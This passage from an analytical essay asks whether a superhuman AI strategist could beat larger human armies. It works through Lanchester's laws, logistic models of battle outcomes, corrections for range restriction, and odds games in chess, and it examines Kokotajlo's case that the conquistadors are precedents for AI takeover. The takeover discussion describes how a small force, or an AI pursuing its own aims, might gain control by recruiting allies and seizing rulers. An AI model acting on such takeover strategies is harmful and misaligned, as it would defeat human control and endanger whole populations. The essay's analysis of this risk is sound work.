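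The linear law applies to blind fire, where a larger force also offers more targets, and to hand-to-hand fighting, where only so many men can reach the enemy at once. Under this law, a soldier whose side is outnumbered two to one needs to be only twice as effective as his opponents. The difference between the laws grows as the odds get worse, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as effective under the square law but ten times as effective under the linear law.

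A strategist can influence who fights whom, but can't make a rifleman shoot a hundred times as well. MacKay shows how much that influence could matter. Suppose 2,000 reds fight 1,000 greens, and each green is three times as effective as a red. If everyone fights at once, the reds win with 1,000 men left. If the greens can fight half of the reds first and then the other half, the greens win with about 577 left, even though neither side's numbers, weapons or training have changed.

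The square law favors the larger force, but it also rewards a general who can divide the enemy and fight the parts one at a time. This quickly gets harder as the enemy's numerical advantage grows. Extending MacKay's formula to soldiers of equal quality implies that a force outnumbered two to one must catch the enemy in more than four separate parts to win, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs more than a hundred. Napoleon did something similar against three armies in 1814 but still lost.

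MacKay also finds a case where the square law overstates how effective the smaller side must be. If a few very effective soldiers face a crowd, they always have targets, while most of the crowd cannot use its weapons against them. The early part of such a battle can follow something close to the linear law, even though both sides are aiming. This might help a small force of well-directed machines, though MacKay warns that the smaller side may still lose later.

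Later tests support Willard and Fain's finding that both laws fit real battles poorly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested the laws on daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War. Neither law fit well, and neither was consistently better than the other. For Kursk, the German offensive against the Soviets in July 1943, both laws explained about a tenth of the variation in daily losses. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that a different analysis, which counted only the troops fighting each day, raised this to 62 per cent for the linear law and 29 per cent for the square law.

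That analysis also split Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, which raised the fit of the laws to around 80 per cent. But assuming that each day's losses equalled the average for that phase did just as well, without using troop numbers. Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason in the ammunition records. From the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle.

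Iwo Jima is the usual counterexample. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which the square law explains 99 per cent of the variation there. But the linear law explains 90 per cent, so a good fit is not much help in choosing between them. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on other data, including Fain's. None of them established the square law or, for practical purposes, the linear law. The figures of four times and twice therefore illustrate how numbers could outweigh skill, but they can't establish how good a strategist must be to beat a real army twice the size of its own.

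### A small edge over many battles

The optimist reading allows a superhuman strategist a modest edge in each battle, and modest edges add up. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its battles, and each result is independent of the others. The chance that it wins at least four out of seven is the sum of its chances of winning exactly four, five, six and seven:

0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.71

A side with a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle has a 71 per cent chance of winning most of seven battles, an 83 per cent chance of winning most of 21, and about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of 101.

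A general can win most of his battles and still lose the war, as Hannibal did. Smith (1998), in *Fighting Battles, Winning Wars*, models war as a random walk in which each battle moves a country one step towards victory or defeat, and a country may surrender early if the war is going badly. In a simple version of this model, the two sides can have different strategic depth. Suppose the strategist's country collapses if it falls three battles behind, while its enemy collapses only if it falls ten behind. With even odds in each battle, the strategist's country wins the war 3 times in 13, or 23 per cent of the time. With a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle, it wins the war 71 per cent of the time (the match with the seven-battle figure is a coincidence).

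This is a difficulty for Nolan, because it means that a larger reserve alone does not overcome a steady advantage in battle. But the winners he describes also rebuilt their armies between defeats. A strategist with a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle will on average win three out of five and lose two, a net gain of one victory. If the enemy can replace one more defeat's worth of losses in that time than the strategist's own side can, that gain disappears. If the enemy replaces losses any faster, the strategist falls further behind the longer the war lasts, despite winning most of the battles.

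A great commander's edge could also shrink as his enemies learn from each defeat, and he has fewer chances to use it if they retreat whenever he appears, as Napoleon's enemies did in 1813. Both would make the true figures lower than the ones above. But an army that has just lost badly is often in poor shape for the next battle, which would make the true figures higher.

The larger a strategist's advantage, the more losses the enemy must replace to stay level. Against a strategist who won nine battles in ten, close to Napoleon's record, the enemy would have to replace the losses from eight more defeats than its opponent suffered in every ten battles. Rome replaced its losses at about that rate for a while. It lost armies to Hannibal at the Trebia, Lake Trasimene and Cannae in less than two years and replaced them all, but it could draw on the manpower of most of Italy, and Hannibal had great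 difficulty getting reinforcements from Carthage.

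## The view that human commanders are too alike to show the effect

Pessimists think the similarity of human commanders may be why replacing a general seems to change so little. Every commander in the battle statistics, including Hannibal, had an ordinary human brain, and many of the generals who fought each other had gone to the same kind of school and read the same books. A superhuman strategist would differ from all of them by much more than they differed from one another.

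### Generals from the same schools

Robert E. Lee and George McClellan fought each other outside Richmond in the summer of 1862. Both had graduated second in their classes at West Point and served as engineers under the same general in the Mexican War. Both commanded through couriers and written orders, could think about only a few things at a time, and had to sleep. Lee still drove off a larger army, so the differences between them mattered, but the two men had almost the same education.

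Most pairs of generals had less in common than Lee and McClellan. In Wellington's day British officers could buy their way up to lieutenant colonel, while revolutionary France promoted sergeants to general within a few years. The battles Rotte and Schmidt studied go back to 1600, when a prince could command an army by birth alone. So the record includes some very poor generals. But poor generals often faced other poor generals, and a general's skill affects a battle only to the extent that it differs from his opponent's. That difference can be as small between two brilliant commanders as between two poor ones.

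The best-known version of the pessimists' premise is about intelligence in general, not war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people wrongly picture intelligence as a long scale with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, the two humans would be very close together. The blog Slate Star Codex discusses this argument along with a remark by the AI researcher Katja Grace that human brains are "nearly identical" compared with those of other animals or other possible brains.

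Grace also collected evidence that points the other way. In many fields, computers took decades to go from the level of a mediocre human to that of the best, which would be odd if the two levels were almost the same. Her explanation is that people with the same basic brain can still differ a good deal because each carries a different set of harmful mutations, much as cars of the same model would perform very differently if each had its own faults. If she is right, pessimists can't infer from the similarity of human brains that generals were similar in skill. A machine could still be far better than the best of them, because even a human brain without harmful mutations could be far from the best possible design.

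Pessimists need the differences in skill between commanders to have been small. By Hickman's estimate, Napoleon's presence multiplied the French odds of winning by about five, though part of that came from his being emperor. If he was only slightly more skilled than his marshals, a slight difference in skill may have had a large effect, and a machine's advantage could be enormous. If he was far more skilled, then there has already been a far better strategist, and he was still defeated in the end. Nobody has measured generalship separately from its results well enough to say which is true.

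### Three conquests by small forces

European generals may have been too alike to show the effect, but some wars were fought between commanders who had learned warfare on different continents. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century, in response to people who thought that an AI with few resources would need godlike technology to take over the world.

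Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. On the way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him there, and Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés beat it and enlisted the survivors. A revolt then drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and took the city from an army of 80,000 to 300,000.

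Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and spent the next months giving orders through his captive. Some of the Inca generals then helped him take the capital, Cuzco. A later puppet ruler rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city.

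Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. At Malacca in 1511 he had 1,500 Portuguese and 800 allies by one contemporary's count, against a sultan with about 20,000 men and thousands of firearms. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, although Afonso attacked Aden that year and failed to take it.

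Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and the training to use it would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the other factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the Europeans had acquired through experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for a century. Pizarro talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that all three men were born geniuses, since one small region was unlikely to produce so many at once. He writes that the conquerors may have been more cunning than their enemies, but not by that much, because "they are only human, after all".

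This is the closest Kokotajlo comes to the argument that commanders are alike. If a moderate advantage over other humans was enough for Cortés, an AI with a similar advantage over its human opponents might achieve something similar, and a superhuman strategist could have a much larger advantage. Kokotajlo adds that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

The Aztec army of 1521 would have outnumbered the 500 men who landed with Cortés by between 160 and 600 to one, but he never fought at those odds. By the final siege of Tenochtitlan, the two sides were roughly similar in size. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo puts native allies at 98 per cent of Cortés's army and describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". This is compatible with the view that the bigger army usually wins,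 but it makes it harder to assume that a strategist who starts with a small army must fight with one.

### The dispute over the conquistadors

Most of the early criticism was about disease. Europeans brought smallpox to peoples who had no immunity. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and two other sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo, who credits Matthew Barnett and others with making this criticism, replied that disease could not have weakened the empires by more than about 90%. If the conquests had seemed to show that a small force could take over a region 10,000 times its size, allowing for disease would reduce that to 1,000 times, which is almost as alarming.

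That arithmetic treats a society that has lost nine people in ten as if it were a healthy one a tenth as large. But the survivors would have lost many of their commanders, and they might also starve with too few people to tend the fields. Kokotajlo later thought the first epidemics had killed closer to half the population. He pointed out that the Black Death was about as deadly in Europe, and he doubted that bands of adventurers had taken over kingdoms there.

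The timing of the smallpox epidemic also partly supports Kokotajlo's argument. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* reports a theory that the virus reached Mexico with the force that the governor of Cuba sent after Cortés. Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage by then, so he gained control of the capital without help from smallpox. But he then lost the city, and he retook it only after smallpox had swept through the region. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three histories. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than one in ten and possibly more than one in two, and a chance near one in ten would mean that the conquest was mostly luck.

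Historians have also disputed the idea that the Spanish were more cunning. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists "sheer cunning" among the myths, according to ICT News. Restall describes the Aztecs as accomplished diplomats who understood hardball politics, and he blames their defeat on disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. Publishers Weekly's review of the book sums up his picture of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". On this view, it is unclear whether the Spanish were using their native allies or the allies were using them. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, got rid of them with Spanish help and were treated better than their neighbours afterwards.

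Kokotajlo considers winning allies a large part of cunning, so the size of the native army supports his explanation. This is a fair reply, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because a much less gifted Spaniard might have had the same allies if the Tlaxcalans were looking for anyone who would fight the Aztecs.

The technological gap is a more serious difficulty, because any part of the outcome it explains is not evidence about strategy. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) calls the fighting in Mexico and Peru "a deeply unequal" contest, against people who had never seen handguns or steel weapons. It argues that 168 men with 67 horses could never have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India, where rulers had both kinds of weapon. Kokotajlo replies that the equipment did not make the Spanish invincible. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more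 comfortable and almost as good, and the Spanish were nearly wiped out several times. After his reading, though, he ranked horses as the most important technology in both conquests, and he thought the boats Cortés built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary.

Subrahmanyam and Parker agree with him that a slight military advantage could be decisive, but only against technologically isolated societies. Modern armies watch each other closely, and few of their methods stay secret for long. A pessimist could answer that all of humanity would be technologically isolated if a machine found methods no human had thought of.

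Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer to explanations based on disease and technology, because his enemies had guns and smallpox was not new to them. But Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans won control of the sea in Asia largely by default, because rulers whose power came from land cared little about war and trade at sea. *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere. Afonso took ports and left the great empires alone. Even at Malacca, the sultan was short of gunpowder and trained gunners, and Chinese merchants told the Portuguese how many men he had.

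Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a third conqueror of the same kind would turn up in the same period, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is better than picking all three for their success, but a search for successful conquerors still leaves out the failures. He guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Juan Ponce de León also failed, and died after local people attacked the colony he was trying to found in Florida. Alistair Hennessy, who credits the conquistadors with real diplomatic and military skill, notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. An invader could capture an emperor and give orders in his name, but scattered bands of hunters had no leader whose capture would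 have the same effect.

The cases therefore support a narrower claim than Kokotajlo's. A few hundred people with unfamiliar weapons and useful experience sometimes gained control of a divided, centralised state by recruiting its enemies and seizing its ruler. This is a reason to doubt that an AI is harmless just because it begins without an army, but it is weak evidence that better planning alone would beat a competent modern state whose people mostly stay loyal.

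### Humans and chimpanzees

Some pessimists look outside human history for a larger gap in ability. Humans are considerably smarter than chimpanzees and control what happens to them, so a machine considerably smarter than humans might come to control what happens to us. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this comparison compelling but objects that it is a single case. Other pairs of species give it little support. Chimpanzees, for example, are far cleverer than rats, but rats have spread over most of the world while chimpanzees are endangered.

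David Chapman makes a deeper objection in *Better without AI*. He writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". In his account, people became powerful in the last few thousand years as each generation added to the tools and knowledge it inherited, without individuals becoming more intelligent. The conquistadors fit this account well. Kokotajlo explains their success by the greater experience they had to draw on, which doesn't require Pizarro to have been more intelligent than the emperor he captured.

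The best answer is that human power depends on both intelligence and culture. A human brain has about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees who grow up among people don't learn algebra or metalworking, so humans presumably needed better brains before they could accumulate so much knowledge. An AI would start with much of what humans have written down, including their military history. Thousands of copies of it could then share whatever any one of them learned, whereas most of a general's experience is lost when he dies. So even if power comes from accumulated knowledge, a machine that accumulates it faster than humans do is still dangerous.

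This answer is weaker for war because the copies could fight millions of simulated battles but would learn only as much about war as the programmers had managed to build into the simulations. They would gain experience of real battles against real enemies no faster than human commanders do.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that chimpanzees can hardly begin to understand human politics or science, but that humans already have concepts that would help them understand even a much greater intelligence. A human staff that lost to a superhuman strategist could study the defeat and copy some of the strategist's methods, or at least learn when to retreat, as Napoleon's enemies did in 1813. So the gap between humans and chimpanzees is probably a poor guide to a war between humans and a machine. The ability to learn would help less in a short war, since the Incas might also have learned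 to deal with Pizarro with a few more years.

### Better plans, and armies that can follow them

This helps the pessimist only if there are much better plans to find. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child, because there is no better strategy to discover. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that many real problems are like this, and that people often fail to find vastly more efficient solutions because "they don't exist". AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited intelligence could predict some things only up to a point, including the behaviour of the human brain. That limit matters in war because a strategist wants to predict what the enemy commander will do.

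The First World War suggests that human generals can miss a better method for years. Weisiger denies that any perfect strategy exists, but he accepts the usual criticism that the generals in that war failed to adapt. In 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, wrote a pamphlet proposing that small groups of infantry push deep into the enemy's trenches and leave the strongpoints to others. The French army printed it, but the large armies took about two more years to make attacks of this kind routine. A superhuman strategist in 1914 might have thought of the method at once and saved a great many lives. It is less clear how much this would have gained, because the successful attacks of 1918 also depended on better artillery methods. The German attacks that year broke through the British lines but did not win the war.

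Laffargue's pamphlet also shows that a new tactic depends on troops who can carry it out. His kind of attack needed sergeants who could make their own decisions under fire, and armies that had trained men to advance in lines had to retrain them first. A superhuman strategist could look for plans that suit the army it has, but that rules out some of the best plans.

Soldiers and officers also have to trust the plan. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a military historian's series on how generals commanded before modern times, explains that soldiers couldn't see enough of the battlefield to judge a plan, so they judged the general by their own culture's idea of a good one. No army has a traditional idea of a good AI general. Kokotajlo suggests that instead of commanding directly, the AI could advise human leaders who give the orders, but it would have to convince those leaders too. Weisiger expects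 a military AI to have blind spots and make some basic errors, especially when it is new. Until the AI had won something, people would find it hard to tell a brilliant but strange plan from one of those errors.

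## What a share of variance can say about a strategist outside the human range

Optimists and pessimists can agree about every battle on record and still disagree about a strategist far better than anyone who fought in one. A simple model shows how. It relates the log-odds of winning a battle (the natural logarithm of the odds) to numbers and generalship:

log-odds of victory = a × ln(force ratio) + b × skill difference

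Apart from those that a named study supplies, the numbers that follow are illustrative. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates.

### The parts of the model

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and adding 0.69 doubles the odds. Because the model uses the logarithm of the force ratio, being outnumbered two to one lowers the log-odds by exactly as much as outnumbering the enemy two to one raises them. The first term is the ratio form of the contest success function, with a in place of m.

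Suppose a is 1.5, so that a side with twice the enemy's men has log-odds of 1.5 × 0.69 = 1.04, or a 74 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that ln(force ratio) has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that in about two-thirds of battles neither side has more than 1.8 times the other's numbers.

The skill difference is one commander's generalship minus his opponent's. Its unit is its standard deviation, so a difference of 1 is a typical gap between opposing generals. If b is 0.6 and the armies are equal in number, a commander one unit better than his opponent wins 65 per cent of the time.

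The rest is chance, represented by a random amount drawn from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a variance of 3.29. The side wins the battle if the sum of the two terms and this random amount is above zero. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reviews a way of deriving such models by assuming that each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random shock, and that the side with the better performance wins.

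Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted much the same model to real battles, adjusting for which armies and wars were involved but not for individual commanders. He found an a of 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 engagements of the Second World War. An a of 1.5 lies between these estimates, though they aren't strictly comparable because the second uses ratios of estimated combat power instead of headcounts.

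### How skill comes to explain eight per cent

If the three parts are independent, their variances add up. Numbers contribute (1.5 × 0.6)² = 0.81, skill contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and chance contributes 3.29, for a total of 4.46. Skill therefore explains 0.36 / 4.46, or about 8 per cent, and numbers explain about 18 per cent. (These are shares of the variation in the underlying total. Skill explains slightly less of the variation in wins and losses, about 6 per cent, because a bare result doesn't record how close the battle was.)

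Now suppose generals had differed twice as much in skill, with each unit of skill worth the same as before. The skill term's variance rises to 1.2² = 1.44 and the total to 5.54, so skill explains 26 per cent of the variance. Its share more than triples with no change in b. The share explained by numbers falls to 15 per cent, although soldiers are as useful as before.

Skill can explain a tiny share of the variance in outcomes even where everyone knows it matters. Abelson (1985) calculated in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* that differences in batting skill explain about a third of one per cent of the variance in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The median of 61 guesses by psychologists at Yale was 25 per cent.

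Yet a batter who averages .320 gets nearly one and a half times as many hits as one who averages .220. The share of variance is small because professional batters are all very good and even the best of them usually fail. The statistician James Hanley replied to Abelson that there was no real paradox, since any outcome with only two possible values is hard to predict one case at a time. Battles recorded as wins and losses are hard to predict for the same reason. It would be foolish for a team manager to pick batters at random because their share is only a third of one per cent, or for a government to pick generals at random because theirs is only eight per cent.

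### Six standard deviations out

We can add to the model a strategist who is six units better than the opposing general. Six is an arbitrary number, but it is safely outside human experience. If skill differences follow a normal curve, a given commander would have an advantage that large in about one in a billion battles.

If each unit goes on adding 0.6, the strategist has log-odds of 3.6 when numbers are equal and wins about 97 per cent of the time. It still has an even chance when outnumbered by about 11 to 1, because 3.6 divided by 1.5 is 2.4, and e^2.4 is about 11.

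Alternatively, the benefit of skill might stop growing at two units, perhaps because a general that skilled already finds nearly every available advantage. The strategist's log-odds would then be 1.2, so it would win about 77 per cent of even battles and could offset being outnumbered by about 2.2 to 1. That would be useful to a state that already has an army, but of little help to an AI with a few hundred men facing an army.

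Skill explains 8.1 per cent of the variation in the first version and 7.5 per cent in the second, a difference too small for any study of battles to detect. Looking only at the most lopsided pairs of commanders hardly helps. A sample of 945 engagements, the size of Hickman's, would contain about 43 in which one commander was more than two units better than the other. With armies of equal size, the better commander would win 81 per cent of these in the first version and 77 per cent in the second, a difference of fewer than two battles.

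How many soldiers the strategist is worth also depends heavily on a. The table keeps b at 0.6 and shows results for Hwang's two values of a and the illustrative one.

| Value of a | Chance of winning with twice the numbers | Odds offset if the effect keeps growing | Odds offset if it stops at two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (seventeenth century) | 62% | about 170 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 (illustrative) | 74% | 11 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
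| 3.42 (Second World War) | 91% | 2.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

There is reason to distrust the figure of 170 to 1, which is hard to believe. Jia and Skaperdas describe an interpretation in which a measures how noisy a conflict is, with a low value meaning that the result is close to a lottery. If seventeenth-century battles were simply noisier, skill would have mattered less in them too, and b should fall along with a. If we halved both from their illustrative values, the strategist could still offset 11 to 1, but it would win 86 per cent of even battles instead of 97. The number of extra soldiers that skill can offset depends on b divided by a, and we can't calculate that ratio from a share of variance unless we also know how much skill and numbers vary.

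### Correcting for a narrow range

Psychologists meet the same problem when they check whether an entrance test predicts performance at work. They can observe only the people who got in, most of whom scored well. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, illustrate this with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores correlate at 0.60 with their performance. Among the top-scoring half, the correlation is only 0.398, so the share of variance explained falls from 36 per cent to 16. The line that relates scores to performance has the same slope in that half as in the full group.

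Karl Pearson published a correction in 1903, though it usually carries the name of the psychologist Robert Thorndike. In the notation of R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a manual page for statistical software, r is the correlation in the narrow group, s is the standard deviation of the predictor there, and S is its standard deviation in the full group. The correlation R in the full group is then

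R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

The formula gives 0.577 when applied to the 0.398, close to the true 0.60. It also reproduces the result of doubling the spread of skill. An 8 per cent share of variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.284. When S/s is 2, the formula raises that correlation to 0.51, or 26 per cent of the variance.

So the pessimist is right that skill would explain a larger share of the variance if commanders differed more, and can calculate how much larger. The formula gives a figure for any spread, and for one six times as wide the figure is 76 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the line stays straight and that the scatter around it stays constant, and optimists and pessimists disagree about the first assumption.

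Dunbar and Linn review how the correction performs when the relationship isn't linear. If the slope is shallower at the extremes than in the middle, the corrected correlation is usually too low, because the people studied come from an extreme and the correction applies their shallow slope to everybody. The record of generals covers ordinary human skill, and a superhuman strategist would be at the extreme. If the effect of skill flattens there, extending the human slope would instead overstate the strategist's advantage.

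The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In one of their examples, researchers study 100 people and want to know the correlation in a group with only three times the spread. The correction raises the observed correlation from 0.19 to 0.50 but doubles the standard error to about 0.2, so any correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 is plausible even if every assumption holds.

S also has to be the spread of some real group, and experts have trouble choosing it even for job applicants. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, traced overcorrection in research on mental ability to the use of national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report flaws in how earlier reviews of hiring methods applied the corrections,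 and fixing them often changed the estimates substantially. No population of generals and superhuman machines exists, so nobody can say what the standard deviation of skill in it would be.

Range restriction does undermine comparisons between skill and troop numbers, which are a common use of the human record. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, a test that employers use for selection has a true correlation of 0.50 with performance, and a different test has one of 0.45. Among people in the top 30 per cent on the selection test, the correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.33, so the better predictor looks like the worse one. Armies choose generals partly for their skill, so the finding that troop numbers explain more than generalship could be partly a result of that selection.

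Perfect selection would make leaders interchangeable. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) points out that Plato wanted this for his rulers. Education and selection would ensure that any replacement made similar decisions. If a staff college made an army's generals equally skilful in this way, replacing one with another would change nothing, and differences in skill would explain none of the variation in results, however much the army owed to its generals' skill.

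### Bad scores, unequal armies and battles nobody fights

The model so far assumes that the measure of skill is accurate and that governments assign generals at random. Neither is true of real data, and the two errors bias b in different directions.

Random mistakes in scoring generals make skill look less important. If half the variation in the scores is error, skill that truly explains 8 per cent of the variation in results will appear to explain 4 per cent. Hindsight can make skill look more important, because scorers who know the outcome may rate the winners too highly. The leadership scores that Rotte and Schmidt used could have both faults.

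Judging leaders directly by their results also inflates their importance, since a leader who takes over in good times gets the credit for them. To test for this, Berry and Fowler measure how much of the variation in results is associated with who was in charge. They then shuffle the order in which the leaders served, keeping each term the same length, and measure again, repeating this many times to find how strong the association would be by chance. For political leaders, the real association was stronger than chance would produce, especially in autocracies. They found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, although earlier studies had typically reported large effects.

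Sports coaches also passed the test. Berry and Fowler's *How Much Do Coaches Matter* finds that they generally account for about 20 to 30 per cent of the variation in a team's success. This figure can't be applied to battles, but it shows that a leader who doesn't play can explain more than 8 per cent of the variation in results.

The test would be hard to apply to armies because it works badly with few leaders, and because armies dismiss generals for losing. A better comparison would use changes of command that had nothing to do with results. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did this for heads of state by comparing economic growth before and after unexpected deaths in office. Generals also die in command. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden was killed halfway through the battle of Lützen in 1632 and his army still won, but one battle can't show how much a commander matters.

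The next distortion comes from how governments assign troops and generals. Suppose that a general one unit better than his opponent also tends to get better-trained troops, which add an unrecorded 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A researcher will then estimate b at about 0.9 when it is really 0.6. If the government instead sends its best general wherever the position is worst, and this lowers his log-odds by 0.3, the estimate will be about 0.3. Napoleon usually had the Imperial Guard, but a desperate government may also turn to its best general, so the net direction is unclear. Jia and Skaperdas compare this to estimating a firm's productivity when its managers have chosen the inputs with that productivity in mind. They add that the course of a battle can change what each side commits to it, as when a side that is clearly losing gives up. They think this is more of a problem in small battles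 than in large ones.

Finally, armies often avoid battles they expect to lose, so many of the encounters that would show most clearly how much numbers and skill matter never happen. Suppose a battle takes place only if each side has at least a one-in-four chance of winning. In the model, this removes about 31 per cent of possible encounters and reduces the share of variance that numbers and skill together explain from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent.

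In the battles that remain, the outnumbered side probably has the better general, so a researcher who left out troop numbers would estimate b at roughly 0.2. Including troop numbers corrects this error, but armies also accept battle for reasons that no data set fully records, so the effect of skill will still look too small.

If we corrected all these distortions perfectly, we would know the true b for human commanders, but we still wouldn't know whether b is the same at six units.

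### What the other three-quarters consists of

Chance accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in the model, but "chance" there means everything the other two terms leave out. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) contrasts a world of skill, where knowing how skilled everyone is explains almost all the variation in outcomes, with a world of luck, where it explains almost none. It measures where a field lies between them by the fraction of the variance left unexplained. In the illustrative battles, the commander's skill alone leaves a fraction of 0.92 unexplained, which makes them look very like a world of luck. But the measure assumes that researchers have identified skill correctly and measured it precisely, which is not true of generals.

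Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, distinguish between errors that better knowledge could in principle remove and errors due to inherent randomness. They argue that in open, changing systems nobody can establish how predictable something is, and that more data may not settle it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work by Salganik and colleagues using data on families who were followed for 15 years. The best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in several of the outcomes, and complicated models barely improved on simple ones. The remaining 80 per cent might be due to luck or to factors that nobody recorded.

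There is some evidence that troop numbers leave out tactical decisions that affect the results of battles. Fain cites a Korean War study whose simulation came within 1 to 13 per cent of actual casualties when simulated units had to follow the real units' tactics. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had set the killing rates so that the simulation matched each battle at its start and end. But Fain also concluded from her own study of sixty engagements that tactics are an important determinant of results.

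The dispute depends a great deal on how much of the 74 per cent comes from generals' decisions. Even a good general has bad days, and historians often blame a heavy cold for Napoleon's sluggish command at Borodino. A single skill rating averages over such days, so their effect becomes part of the model's chance term. Suppose that a quarter of the chance term is this variation in how well the same general decides. A strategist who always decided as well as a general of average skill does on his best day in forty or so would then win about 88 per cent of even battles.

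I find no extrapolation in this case, since every one of the strategist's decisions would be within human reach.

It requires that the better decision was recognisable beforehand. If a general's best days came mostly from lucky gambles, a strategist could not reproduce them.

If the 74 per cent is all genuine chance, that helps the optimist's case less than one might expect. Chance dominates the illustrative battles because the opposing generals are so close in skill. A lead of six units outweighs chance, so the strategist still wins 97 per cent of the time if the effect keeps growing.

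Some accidents, however, may decide a battle no matter who is better. Suppose that something like a sudden storm or an exploding magazine decides one battle in ten, and that each side is equally likely to benefit. No strategist could then win more than 95 per cent of its battles, and the one with a six-unit lead would win about 93 per cent. For a general one unit better than his opponent, these accidents lower the chance of winning only from 65 per cent to 63, so it would be hard to tell from the human record whether some battles were decided by accidents that no skill could overcome.

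### The same AI on both sides

The model uses the difference in skill between the two sides, so a strategist that could offset odds of 11 to 1 against a human keeps that advantage only while the enemy has nothing comparable. If both armies follow the advice of equally good AIs, the skill difference returns to nearly zero, and numbers and chance decide the outcome. The side with twice the men then wins 74 per cent of the time, as it would with two equally good human generals.

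How closely matched the two AIs must be depends again on whether the effect of skill levels off. If every unit of skill keeps adding 0.6, an AI one unit better than its rival wins 65 per cent of even battles, and each government has a reason to want the next version. If the effect stops growing at two units above human generals, both AIs are past that point and the better one has no advantage, so a country could safely have a slightly worse AI than its rival.

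Equality also requires each AI to work for its own side. A government defending itself against an AI that pursues its own aims would need an equally good strategist that was loyal to the government, and a copy of the attacking AI might not be.

In wars between well-matched AIs, differences between strategists would explain almost none of the variation in results, while troop numbers would explain about 20 per cent. But if the effect of skill keeps growing, an army that switched its AI off would lose about 97 per cent of its otherwise even battles, so the small share for strategists would not mean that an army could do without its AI.

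## What games show about trading skill for material

Chess has a long tradition of odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Programs have been better than any human for about twenty years, so odds games between programs and humans show directly how much material a superhuman player can give up and still win. Human battles can't show how many soldiers a six-unit lead in skill would be worth, because no general has had one.

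### An amateur with an extra rook

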